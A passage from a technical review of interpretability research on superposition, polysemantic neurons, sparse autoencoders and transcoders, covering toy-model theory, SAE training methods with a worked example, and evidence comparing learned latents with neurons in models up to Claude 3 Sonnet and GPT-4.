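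Small overlaps still add up when many features are active at once, so the width a layer needs depends mainly on *k*, the number of features active together, and only weakly on *d*, the total number of features. Compressed sensing methods, which reconstruct sparse signals from few measurements, can recover all *d* feature values from roughly *k* log(*d*/*k*) dimensions by searching for a small set of active features that explains the activations.

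A network's next layer cannot run such a search, because it reads the activations through one matrix and then applies a simple nonlinearity. According to Shi and colleagues, Garg and colleagues proved in 2026 that reading every combination accurately through a single matrix with no nonlinearity requires a width that grows nearly with the square of *k*. Doubling the number of active features then roughly quadruples the required width, while the search methods need only about twice the width. A ReLU can help, as in the pentagon example, but there is no equally general bound for a matrix followed by a ReLU.

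Both kinds of readout use *W*, which researchers studying a trained network don't know. But if every activation vector is a sum of a few directions from one long list, researchers can search for such a list using a large sample of activations. This method is called sparse coding, and Olshausen and Field developed it for natural images in 1996. Standard methods such as principal component analysis return at most *m* directions, so they cannot find more features than there are dimensions. The sparse autoencoder is a fast form of sparse coding.

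Even if a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations well, its directions may not be the right ones. According to Shi and colleagues, Cui and colleagues (2025) analysed the best possible sparse autoencoder in settings with known features and found that it recovers those features only under strict conditions on sparsity.

### The inference to neurons

As an argument against using neurons as units, the reasoning runs as follows.

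1. A model benefits from representing more features than a layer has neurons.
2. These features are sparse, so the resulting interference costs little.
3. Each feature corresponds to a direction, and the layer's activations are the sum of the directions of the active features.
4. Therefore the layer will represent more features than it has neurons, neurons will be polysemantic, and features will not line up with them.

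The first premise is plausible, but nobody has counted a language model's features. The world has more properties than a layer has neurons, though a model may ignore most of them. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes two cases in a toy model. If the network represents no more than *m* features, their directions can all be at right angles. With more than *m*, some directions must overlap, and the network may represent some or all of the available features. We don't know which case applies to the layers of real models.

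A language model's vocabulary is the clearest case of a model having more features than dimensions. A model typically has to distinguish tens of thousands of tokens using a residual stream of a few thousand numbers. Liu and colleagues (2025), whose work Shi and colleagues review, treated tokens as features and derived from a toy model that loss should fall in proportion to 1/*m*. In open language models, they found that it falls roughly as 1/*m* to the power 0.91, close to the prediction. But their evidence for superposition in these models comes from the matrix that turns the final residual stream into token scores, so it provides little information about MLP neurons. Gurnee and colleagues did study MLP neurons, and found three whose sum picked out "social security", but they did not try to show that the layer had more features than neurons.

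How sparse features must be depends on the model. In Scherlis and colleagues' toy model, sharing dimensions helps only if a feature's kurtosis is above 3, the value for a bell curve. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a quantity's deviation from its mean, divided by the square of its variance, and is high for quantities that are usually near their average and occasionally far from it. A feature that is either on or off meets this condition if it is on less than about 21% of the time. Many features easily meet it, such as whether a token refers to Martin Luther King, which few tokens do. Whether other features meet it depends on how one describes them. For example, "the text is in French" is rarely true of web text, but "the language of the text" always has a value.

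There is good evidence that many features are linear. Simple linear classifiers can detect them, and adding a feature's direction to the activations often changes the output in the expected way. Some features, such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, are probably not single directions. The argument still holds with such exceptions, because it only requires that there be more linear features than neurons.

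The premises support the conclusion less than they seem to. If a layer has 1,000 neurons and represents 1,001 features along different directions, the features can't all have their own neurons. But 999 of them could, with the other two sharing the last neuron. Even with many more features, each neuron might respond strongly to one and faintly to dozens of others. The premises imply that some neurons have more than one meaning, but not how many do or how strong the additional meanings are. Several researchers claimed in 2026 that most neurons have one main meaning, which is compatible with the premises.

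The bottleneck experiments can't settle this either, because the compressed layer *h* has no nonlinearity, so it has no privileged basis. It is a better model of the residual stream than of MLP activations. But Elhage and colleagues found both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons in other toy networks, which fits the weaker conclusion.

Another gap is that the features in the toy models were chosen in advance. Elhage and colleagues generated the data from sparse, independent features and trained the network to reproduce them. A language model is trained to predict text, and nobody knows in advance what its features are or whether it has a definite set of them. The independence assumption alone makes a large difference. In toy models by Prieto and colleagues (2026), described by Shi and colleagues, features that tend to occur together can form clusters and rings instead of spreading apart,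 because their overlaps help the network reconstruct them. The experiments show that ordinary training produces superposition when the data and the objective have the assumed structure, but not whether language has that structure. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

### Superposition and polysemanticity come apart

Polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition, because neurons can also be polysemantic in a layer with no more features than neurons, as in the earlier example of cats and cars. If that were the usual case, researchers would need a better set of *m* directions, but not a dictionary many times larger than the layer.

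Polysemantic neurons can also be an accident of training. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024), Lecomte and colleagues studied small networks with enough neurons for every feature. The random starting weights sometimes link two features most strongly to the same neuron, and training then strengthens the overlap, for instance because of a penalty that encourages sparse activity. Such overlaps are common even with spare neurons. If 100 features each start on a randomly chosen neuron out of 1,000, we should expect about five pairs to share one.

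It isn't clear how much of the polysemanticity in large models arises this way. In Lecomte and colleagues' basic set-up, two features never occur in the same input, so sharing a neuron does no harm. Training might separate features that do occur together. Gong, Lai and colleagues (2026) also found some evidence against pure chance. In *Signal in the Noise*, they report that patterns of interference between unrelated features in two small language models carried over to larger ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

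Some apparent polysemanticity may come from how researchers measure it. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that the inputs that make a neuron seem to represent several concepts may contain the same word in different senses. For example, a neuron that responds to the word "bank" would seem to represent both rivers and finance.

Superposition can also occur without polysemantic neurons. Suppose an MLP has 2,048 neurons, each with one meaning, and writes to a 512-dimensional residual stream. The stream can then hold more features than it has dimensions, but the 2,048 directions that the neurons write must overlap. Neurons would be ideal units for analysing the MLP, but a researcher would need learned directions to read the stream.

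### Storing features and computing with them

That last example depends on the difference between storing features and computing them. An MLP layer uses its neurons to compute new features from old ones, such as "A and B are both present". The case for directions within the MLP is strongest if the layer computes more such features than it has neurons. The bottleneck experiments do not test this, because the network in them only has to preserve its input.

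Networks can compute in superposition in principle. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni and colleagues, 2024) gives a construction that computes "A and B" for every pair of on/off features. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it becomes active when at least two features in its subset are on. No neuron is dedicated to a single pair. The average activation of the neurons connected to both A and B indicates whether both are on. Other pairs also activate some of these neurons, but the average is still close to the right answer if few features are on at once. The construction is more a proof of possibility than a practical design, because the required width grows with the eighth power of log *d*, where *d* is the number of features. For a million features, that power is about 25 billion.

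Superposition lets a network store many more features than it can compute. For a fixed number of simultaneously active features, *m* dimensions can store a number of features that is exponential in *m*. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that for a broad class of tasks, including the computation of "A and B" for chosen pairs, a network needs on the order of √(*m′* log *m′*) neurons to compute *m′* features. The proof relies on counting parameters. A layer with *m* inputs and *m* neurons has *m*² weights, which must specify which of many possible sets of features the network computes. Ignoring constant factors, a million computed features would need a few thousand neurons, so the bound still allows far more features than neurons. It applies to an architecture that must be able to carry out any task in the class, so a particular task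 may need fewer neurons.

It is less clear whether training finds such solutions. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to output the absolute values of sparse features, and it learned to do so with shared neurons. Later experiments, which Shi and colleagues review, produced conflicting results. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. It achieved a lower loss than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the others, and they took this as evidence of computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the set-up had accidentally mixed the features slightly in the target outputs, and that the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing.

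Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) repeated the task without the mixing. When they trained the network on the usual squared error, it again handled only half of the features. It learned to handle all of them when they used the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily. Each feature then used five to seven neurons, and each neuron took part in ten to twelve features. In every pair of features they tested, moving one feature's activation pattern to the other's neurons also moved the strongest output to that other feature. Small networks can therefore learn to compute in superposition, but whether they do depends on the training objective.

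Interference can affect a network's weights as well as its activations. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025), Olah, Turner and Conerly describe interference in the weights as a central problem in moving from explaining a model's behaviour on one example to explaining its circuits in general.

Researchers may also see computation in superposition where a model makes no use of it. Hänni and colleagues showed that suitable random, untrained MLPs already allow a linear readout of "A and B" for every pair of features. Finding a direction that tracks such a combination in a trained model therefore shows that the information is available there, but not that the model uses it.

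## How a sparse autoencoder finds directions within a layer

Given a sample of activation vectors, sparse coding estimates a set of directions and how strongly each direction contributes to each vector. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this with a small neural network, which makes it fast enough for billions of vectors.

### From image patches to language models

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, treated small patches of nature photographs as weighted sums of basic patterns. They looked for patterns that minimised the sum of the squared error of the rebuilt patch and a penalty that was lower when a few weights were large and the rest were near zero. One version of the penalty was the sum of the weights' absolute values, known as the L1 norm, which SAEs later adopted. The patterns that emerged were small edge-like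 shapes, each with its own position, angle and scale, much like those that cells in the visual cortex respond to. The experiment used 192 patterns for patches of 256 pixels, so it had fewer directions than dimensions. Olshausen and Field examined the case of more directions than dimensions a year later in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997).

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, applied sparse coding to word vectors, which represent each word by a list of numbers based on the words that occur near it. They argued that the vector for "tie" is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its senses, such as the item of clothing and the drawn match. There are infinitely many ways to write a single vector as a sum. Requiring all the words to share about 2,000 directions narrows the choice, because a "clothing"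 direction must also help rebuild "shoe" and "jacket". The same reasoning applies to SAEs, which use activation vectors instead of word vectors.

These methods find the weights for each vector by an iterative search. *SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) replaced the search with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, with 1,000 hidden units for word vectors of 300 numbers. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) returned to iterative search but applied it to a transformer, BERT, using a single dictionary for all 12 layers. One direction corresponded to "left" as a verb. At the bottom of the network it responded to every sense of the word, but by layer 4 its activation alone identified the verb with an F1 score of 96.5%, about the same as a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech.

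In 2022, Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* tested an autoencoder with an L1 penalty on artificial activations made from twice as many known features as dimensions. The autoencoder recovered the features almost completely, with dictionaries from one to eight times the true number of features and over an almost tenfold range of penalties. When the penalty was too weak, it still reconstructed the data well but learned the wrong directions. Results on a small language model looked different enough from the artificial case that Conjecture called for more experiments. *Replication Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models* later reproduced the success on artificial data.

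Two papers from the autumn of 2023 made SAEs a standard tool for language models: *Towards Monosemanticity* and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023). Both reported latents that were easier to interpret than neurons.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

The first step is to collect activations from a trained model, whose weights stay fixed throughout. Bricken and colleagues ran a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons on 40 million passages and recorded the neurons' values after the ReLU for 250 tokens in each passage. They shuffled the resulting 10 billion vectors and trained the autoencoder on just over 8 billion of them. Cunningham and colleagues mainly used the residual stream, so most of their latents are not combinations of neurons.

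For an activation vector *x*, the SAE of Bricken and colleagues computes

*f* = ReLU(*E*(*x* − *b*) + *c*),

*x̂* = *Df* + *b*.

The first line is the encoder. Each row of the matrix *E* contains one latent's weights on the layer's activations. The list *f* holds the latents' own activations, and the bias *c* determines how large each latent's weighted sum must be before the latent becomes active. The second line is the decoder. Each column of *D* is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction *x̂*, and the columns together are the dictionary. The bias *b* is a baseline that the encoder subtracts from the layer's activations and the decoder adds back.

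Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *c* to minimise the average of

*L* = |*x* − *x̂*|² + λ Σ *fᵢ*.

The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the L1 norm of *f* because a ReLU's output is never negative. The coefficient λ sets the balance between them. Counting the active latents would penalise density more directly, but the count usually stays the same when a weight changes slightly, so gradient-based training can't use it.

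Dividing a latent's encoder weights and bias by ten and multiplying its decoder column by ten leaves the reconstruction unchanged but cuts the latent's penalty to a tenth. Training could therefore lower the loss without making the latents any sparser. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of every decoder column at 1. Some later SAEs instead multiply each latent's penalty by the length of its decoder column.

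Bricken and colleagues chose this simple encoder over a more powerful search partly because a stronger search might recover features that the model cannot access. Their encoder, one matrix followed by a ReLU, is about as powerful as the model's own MLP layers, which reduces this risk. Some risk remains because a dictionary many times wider than the MLP has many more chances to include a feature that the model never uses.

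### A worked forward pass

The numbers in this example are invented. A layer has two neurons, P and Q, and the SAE has three latents. Their decoder directions, each of length 1, are (1, 0), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8), and the encoder rows are the same. The baseline *b* is (3, 4), each entry of *c* is −1, and λ is 2. On one token, P is 0 and Q is 8.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Subtract the baseline | (0, 8) − (3, 4) = (−3, 4) |
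| Read along the three encoder rows | −3, 5, −1.4 |
| Add the encoder bias | −4, 4, −2.4 |
| Apply the ReLU | 0, 4, 0 |
| Decode | 4 × (−0.6, 0.8) + (3, 4) = (0.6, 7.2) |
| Reconstruction loss | 0.6² + 0.8² = 1 |
| Sparsity penalty | 2 × 4 = 8 |

Only the second latent is active, and the total loss is 9. The reconstruction is slightly off because the vector (−3, 4) is 5 times the second direction, but the latent's activation is only 4. An activation of 5 would reconstruct the vector exactly, but the L1 penalty would raise the total loss to 10.

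Suppose that the first and second directions are both present with strength 5, which makes the neurons (5, 8). The two directions partly cancel, so the encoder reads only 2 along each of them, and the bias reduces this to 1. If the first two encoder rows were (1, 0.75) and (0, 1.25) instead, neither would respond to the other latent's direction, and both readings would be 5 before the bias. The reading and writing directions would then differ, as in the earlier example of cats and cars. Bricken and colleagues found this difference in trained encoders, where latents with similar decoder directions had encoder rows that pointed further apart. Cunningham and colleagues forced the encoder and decoder weights to be equal, which did no harm on the residual stream but seemed to hurt performance on MLP data.

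### Reading a latent

Training gives each latent a direction but doesn't label what it represents. To form a hypothesis about what it might represent, researchers look at the tokens where the latent is most active, as they do for neurons, and ideally at some where it is only weakly active. They then test whether the latent affects the output in a way that fits the hypothesis. In an ablation, they subtract the latent's activation times its direction from the layer's activations and run the rest of the model.

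Cunningham and colleagues examined one latent that was active mostly on apostrophes. Removing it mainly lowered the score for "s" as the next token, which is consistent with a latent for apostrophes in words like "let's". Two other latents responded to the apostrophes in words like "I'll" and "don't", so labelling the first latent "apostrophes" based only on the tokens that activated it most would have been too broad.

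In a one-layer model, researchers can also estimate a latent's effect on the output directly from the weights. They multiply the latent's direction by the MLP's output matrix and then by the matrix that produces token scores to see which tokens the latent makes more likely. Bricken and colleagues also held latents at a high value while the model generated text. These tests are somewhat informative because SAE training uses only the activations, so if a latent's effect on the output matches the text that activates it, the training objective did not directly produce the match.

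### Faults in training and their repairs

The shrinkage in the worked example is a general problem. With one active latent, the L1 penalty lowers its best activation by λ/2, however strong the underlying signal is. One remedy is *p*-annealing, which replaces each *fᵢ* in the penalty with *fᵢ* to the power *p* and moves *p* from 1 towards 0 during training. When *p* is 0.1, shrinking an activation from 5 to 4 barely reduces the penalty.

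Other designs separate whether a latent is active from how active it is. The gated SAE, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2024, computes one number to determine whether each latent is on and another to determine its strength. The sparsity penalty applies only to the first. A JumpReLU SAE uses one number and a learned threshold for each latent, setting values below the threshold to zero and leaving values above it unchanged. With a threshold of 1 and no encoder bias, the second latent in the example would have an activation of 5 instead of 4. The penalty can then apply to the number of active latents, although training needs an approximate gradient near the threshold.

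A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty. It keeps the *k* largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the sparsity directly instead of searching for a suitable λ. But every token gets the same *k*, even though some tokens need far more latents to describe than a comma does. BatchTopK (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) instead keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so the number of latents can vary between tokens while the average stays at *k*. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection, so that a token's latents no longer depend on the other tokens in the batch.

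Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues introduced Matryoshka SAEs in 2025 to address a different problem. As a dictionary grows, general latents tend to be replaced by many specific ones, or to stop firing on inputs that a specific latent covers. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries together. For example, the first 1,000 latents have to reconstruct the activations on their own, as do the first 4,000 and the full 16,000. The loss adds up the errors at every size, so the early latents have to stay general enough to be useful without the later ones.

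Many latents also die during training, meaning that they stop activating on any input. A dead latent receives no gradient, so ordinary training cannot revive it. Subramanian and colleagues had noticed a related weakness of the L1 penalty in word vectors. The penalty is the same whether activation is split between two units or concentrated in one while the other stays at zero. Bricken and colleagues revived dead latents by resampling. At four points in training, they found the latents that had been inactive for the last 12,500 steps and picked inputs that the SAE was reconstructing badly. They pointed each dead latent's decoder direction at one of these inputs and gave its encoder a small weight in the same direction, so that the latent would start out weakly active on similar inputs. Resampling lowered the loss and increased the number of latents that were probably interpretable, but it also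 caused sudden jumps in the loss during training.

Some proposals from 2026 try to prevent such problems instead of repairing them. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) examines the inner product of each latent's encoder row and decoder column. When only one latent is active and there is no bias, an inner product of 1 means that the encoder recovers exactly the strength that the decoder wrote. In standard SAEs, many latents had values close to 1, but a large group had values near 0. Forcing the inner product to be 1 for every latent reduced the share of dead latents from about 20% to almost none in the paper's smaller ReLU dictionaries. It also improved reconstruction and made dictionaries from different seeds more alike. The method was tested on only two model families. The inner product correlated at just 0.32 with automated interpretability scores, so a latent with the right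 value can still be hard to interpret.

In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2026) observed that a latent learns a single feature most reliably when it is active about as often as the feature occurs, so their training method adjusts the latents' biases to control how often they are active. They proved that the method recovers every feature if the data follow their statistical model, and reported that a practical version outperformed standard methods on language models with up to 2 billion parameters. The proof applies to a language model only as far as the model's activations resemble the assumed data, which is hard to check without already knowing the features.

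### What the method assumes

These repairs do not change the form of an SAE's output, which is a list of directions, each with a single non-negative strength, whatever the structure of the layer. For a circular arrangement such as the days of the week, the SAE needs several separate latents, and nothing in its output indicates that they belong together. The decoder also adds directions, so it can only approximate a representation in which one feature changes how the model represents another.

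Sparsity favours short explanations, but it also assumes that each feature is rarely active. A feature present on half of all tokens adds to the L1 penalty on each of those tokens, or takes up one of the *k* places in a TopK SAE. Training may therefore split it into rarer features even if the model represents it as one.

The standard SAE also works on one layer at a time. Yun and colleagues could follow the "left" direction as it became more selective only because all of BERT's layers shared a dictionary. When each layer has its own SAE, several SAEs can learn the same direction, with no link between the copies. Separate SAEs also cannot represent a feature as one unit if the model computes it gradually over several layers.

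The most important assumption may be in the objective, which measures how accurately the SAE reconstructs activations, regardless of how the model uses them. In the worked example, the error was 0.6 on P and 0.8 on Q, so the error on Q added more to the loss. But if the next matrix multiplies P by 10 and Q by 0, only the smaller error on P affects the model. An SAE can therefore use latents to represent variation that has no effect on the model and miss a weak signal that has a large effect. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that the latents could in theory reflect structure in the training data that is irrelevant to what the network does, so they tested the effects on the output separately.

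### Transcoders

Even a perfect reconstruction of an MLP's output would not explain how the MLP computed it. Suppose one SAE decomposes the MLP's input and another decomposes its output. A researcher finds that, on one text, an input latent for Polish surnames activates a certain output latent. This does not show whether English surnames would activate it too, or whether Polish surnames always do. The input latent affects the output latent through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so the size of the effect depends on everything else in the input.

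Dunefsky and Chlenski (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoid this by replacing the MLP. A transcoder has the same kind of encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it receives the MLP's input *x* and learns to produce the MLP's output:

*f* = ReLU(*Ex* + *c*), *y* = *Df* + *b*,

*L* = |MLP(*x*) − *y*|² + λ Σ *fᵢ*.

A transcoder is in effect a wider MLP in which only a few hidden units, called latents, are active at a time. Each latent reads from the original MLP's input and writes to its output without passing through the original neurons.

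This makes the connections between latents in different layers much simpler. If latent *i* in an earlier transcoder has activation *fᵢ* and decoder direction *dᵢ*, and latent *j* in a later one has encoder row *eⱼ*, then the direct contribution of *i* to *j* at the same token is

*fᵢ* × (*dᵢ* · *eⱼ*).

Only *fᵢ* depends on the text, so a researcher can calculate the second factor once from the weights and use it for every input. A contribution that reaches another token through attention needs an extra term for how strongly the attention head links the two positions.

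Using a transcoder instead of an SAE does not seem to make latents much harder to interpret or a model's predictions much worse. Dunefsky and Chlenski judged 50 transcoder latents and 50 SAE latents without knowing which were which, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents, too small a difference to favour either. They also put transcoders and SAEs of similar sparsity into three language models, and the transcoders preserved the models' predictions at least as well. But they had tuned the learning rate for transcoders and reused it for the SAEs, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage.

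A transcoder's training objective is closer to explaining computation than an SAE's is, because the transcoder has to capture how the MLP's outputs depend on its inputs. But it learns only from this overall input-output behaviour. Two networks can produce nearly the same outputs through different intermediate steps, so a transcoder's latents may describe a different computation from the one the original neurons perform. Transcoders also keep the assumption that a few single directions are enough, although the latents of a cross-layer transcoder can also write to several later layers.

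## The case for sparse autoencoder features

The case for sparse autoencoder features rests mostly on comparison with neurons. Supporters concede that the features are imperfect, but argue that they are much easier to understand than neurons and that they affect the model's output as their descriptions suggest. The strength of this evidence depends on how fairly researchers treated the neurons. A neuron can seem easier to interpret than it is if researchers inspect only its strongest activations, or harder if they mix its positive and negative activations, which may have different meanings.

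### Features with no neuron of their own

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of many sizes on the 512 neurons of their one-layer transformer and studied one with 4,096 latents in detail. They set aside 460 latents that were never or almost never active and ran a series of tests on a few of the others. One of those few latents responds to Arabic script, which Farsi and Urdu also use.

Bricken and colleagues studied a latent that responds to Arabic text. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the tokens in the training data but 81% of the tokens that activate this latent. That share rises from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% at activations above 5. The latent is inactive on some Arabic text, such as the prefix "al-", which activates a different latent. Removing the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. When the researchers held it at its highest observed value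 while the model continued a list of numbers, the model generated Arabic script.

No single neuron responds to Arabic script as the latent does. Only one of the 512 neurons has any Arabic script among the 20 examples that activate it most, and only one of its 20 examples contains it. The neuron whose activity is most similar to the latent's responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The latent's direction gives 27 neurons a weight of at least 0.1 in absolute value, and the three largest of these weights by absolute value are negative.

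Bricken and colleagues ran similar tests on latents for DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64, a way of writing binary data as text. They chose all four latents because a simple formula can recognise the relevant text. The tests therefore show that such latents exist, but not how common they are.

The comparison with neurons is fair, because the search for a matching neuron used each neuron's whole range of activity as well as its strongest examples. The search could still miss a small group of neurons that together represent a feature, like the three that picked out "social security". Neel Nanda's replication on another one-layer model, which Bricken and colleagues published with their paper, suggests that such groups are uncommon. A single neuron accounted well for the directions of about 4% of latents, and two to ten neurons for another 4%. The other 92% were spread across more neurons. However,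 a layer of only 512 neurons processing a very broad range of text is an extreme case, so these results may understate how well neurons work as units in larger models.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) looked for hidden features in a much larger network whose neurons researchers already knew well. InceptionV1's known curve-detecting neurons don't cover some orientations. Gorton trained SAEs on five early layers and measured how the latents responded to artificial curves of many orientations and sizes. Some latents matched the known neurons, and others filled the gaps. This is good evidence because researchers could already tell from the known neurons which orientations were missing.

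Gorton also examined a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into three latents, one for each orientation and one for both. With a stronger sparsity penalty, the latent for both orientations weakened and the other two strengthened, as one would expect if the combined latent were an artefact of the SAE. But the penalty favours using one latent per curve instead of two, so the change may reflect the training objective more than the network.

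Gorton drew example images from ten levels of activation, so the latents' apparent clarity does not depend only on the images that activate them most strongly. But the cases are hand-picked, and Gorton presents them as early results without a systematic comparison.

### Human judgements

To compare typical latents with typical neurons, Bricken and colleagues had a co-author, Adam Jermyn, rate a random sample of both without knowing which were which. He rated 412 sets of examples from 162 latents and neurons. Each set came from one of 11 equal intervals between zero and the unit's highest activation. He scored each set from 0 to 14, based on his confidence in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted the examples and the unit's effect on the output.

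The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that the rater could not form a hypothesis about what the neuron represented.

This test is fairer to neurons than most. It covers their whole activation range, and because they are ReLU neurons, they have no negative activations to mix with the positive ones. However, it relies on a single rater, who may sometimes have guessed which kind of unit he was looking at. Up to 3 of the 14 points were for specificity, which favours the dictionary because it has eight times as many latents as the layer has neurons, so each latent has less to cover. These weaknesses are unlikely to explain a gap of 12 points, but they make it hard to tell how much of the gap comes from better directions and how much from having more of them.

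In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) recruited 481 people to test units from two image classifiers, and 392 completed the study successfully. In each trial, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two further images belonged with the strongly activating ones. Some participants were tested only on neurons, and others only on directions from a learned dictionary. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

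| Classifier and contrasting images | Dictionary directions | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, any objects | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| ResNet50, similar objects | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| VGG16, similar objects | 81.5% | 77.1% |

In the original experiments, people could sometimes answer correctly by ruling out the kind of animal in the contrasting images. For the experiments with similar objects, Colin and colleagues prevented this by choosing contrasting images from the same or related categories. The advantage of dictionary directions over neurons on ResNet50 then grew from about 5 points to 9. Dictionary directions were also easier to recognise in deeper layers, whereas neurons showed no clear trend.

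Colin and colleagues built the dictionary with non-negative matrix factorisation, not an SAE. This method rebuilds activations as sums of directions that have no negative entries. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most, learned ten directions from the layer's activations on those images, and tested the direction that was most often the strongest. They therefore compared each neuron with a direction fitted to that neuron's own top images. Such a direction is easier to get right than a dictionary for the whole layer.

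All nine images came from the 150 that activated the unit most, which probably makes the neurons look more interpretable than they are. It may do the same for the dictionary directions, because Szegedy and colleagues found that even random directions have top images that look coherent, and the experiments did not include random directions. Participants who saw neurons were right more than three-quarters of the time. The advantage of learned directions looks real, but much smaller than the ratings of the one-layer language model suggest.

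### Automated scores

Researchers adapted the automated procedure that Bills and colleagues had used on GPT-2 XL to dictionaries with thousands or millions of latents. Bricken and colleagues had Claude explain each unit and use the explanation to predict the unit's activations on examples from the whole activation range. Its predictions were better for latents than for neurons. Claude also used the explanations to judge which tokens a unit makes more likely, and was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

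In a control experiment in the same paper, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the transformer's weights, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained another SAE on the result. The shuffled model's latents had a higher median score for predicted activations than the trained model's, because many of them responded to a single token, which is easy to explain. Apart from these single-token latents, the trained model's latents scored higher, and the shuffled model's scored about the same as neurons. A high score for predicted activations therefore shows that a latent is easy to describe, but not that the model has learned the corresponding feature. The test on output tokens is better evidence of learning, because the shuffled model's latents scored no better than chance on it.

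The size of the latents' advantage also depends on how much weight the score gives to text on which they are inactive. Latents are rarely active, so evaluators include far more examples that activate them than random text would contain. When Bricken and colleagues reweighted the results to correct for this, many latents' scores fell almost to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less. They argue that the correction is too harsh on latents, because a latent is so rarely active that even a few false alarms outweigh everything else.

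Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, developed cheaper scores that test an explanation with yes-or-no judgments. In "detection", a language model uses the explanation to judge whether a passage activates the latent. In "fuzzing", it judges whether the marked tokens in a passage are the ones that activate it. They applied the method to millions of latents in two open models and estimated that explaining a million of them would cost about $200. They also found that explanations based only on the strongest examples were often more precise but did not cover the rest of a latent's range.

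A yes-or-no test suits latents because they are exactly zero on most tokens, while neurons in a gated MLP almost never are. To score neurons this way, researchers must choose a cut-off and decide whether strong positive and strong negative activations count as the same. If they pool the two, a neuron with one clear meaning on each side will look polysemantic. Low scores for neurons may then be mostly a result of these choices.

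Cunningham and colleagues compared latents in the residual stream of small Pythia models with the stream's own coordinates, random directions, and directions found by principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, while ICA looks for directions whose activations are as independent of one another as possible. Across 150 units of each kind, latents scored far higher in early layers, but they did no better than ICA in layer 4 and had almost no advantage in the final layer. Their scores were also modest in absolute terms, with the first five latents in one dictionary scoring between −0.11 and 0.57.

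Cunningham and colleagues replaced negative values with zero for the coordinates and random directions, which avoids mixing the two signs but ignores whatever the negative values represent. The scores also came from a mixture of the strongest examples and random text, so they mainly test whether an explanation can distinguish strong activations from none. A bigger limitation is that the residual stream's coordinates are not neurons and make a weak baseline. ICA is a stronger baseline, but the researchers fitted it to less data because it was slow to run. According to Bricken and colleagues, an earlier report by Cunningham did compare latents with neurons, using an MLP layer of a six-layer model, and the latents were substantially more interpretable.

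### Scaling to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

After the early results on small models, Bricken and colleagues expected cost and engineering to be major obstacles to analysing large ones. They estimated that an SAE with 100 latents per neuron for a single MLP layer of 10,000 neurons would have about 20 billion parameters. But in 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported SAEs for their large commercial models.

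*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) studied Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. According to ckodser's summary, the researchers trained SAEs with 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream at the model's middle layer. Willison mentions latents for sycophantic praise and sarcastic praise. The best-known latent corresponds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers could steer the model by clamping latents, which means fixing their activations at a chosen value, according to labindex's entry. The experiment with the bridge latent became known as "Golden Gate Claude".

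In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained SAEs on GPT-2 small and on a series of models with GPT-4's architecture, including GPT-4 itself. For the GPT-4 series, they used the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the network, where they expected many features not yet specialised for predicting the next token. Their basic measures were L0 and the reconstruction error divided by the error from always predicting the average activations.

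These studies answered the objection that SAEs work only on toy models, but they are weaker evidence that latents are better units of analysis than neurons. Both sets of SAEs decompose the residual stream rather than neuron activations, and Gao and colleagues' basic measures do not test whether people can understand the latents. The bridge experiment shows that changing a latent can change the model's behaviour. It does not show that the model uses that latent without intervention, or that latents steer better than other directions. Later benchmarks tested the steering comparison.

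### Latents as causes of behaviour

A more informative causal test is to find which latents affect something the model already does. Cunningham and colleagues studied sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to supply the recipient's name. They ran Pythia-410M on one of these sentences and on a copy with a different recipient. They then transferred latent activations from the second run to the first and measured how close the model's prediction came to its prediction for the copy.

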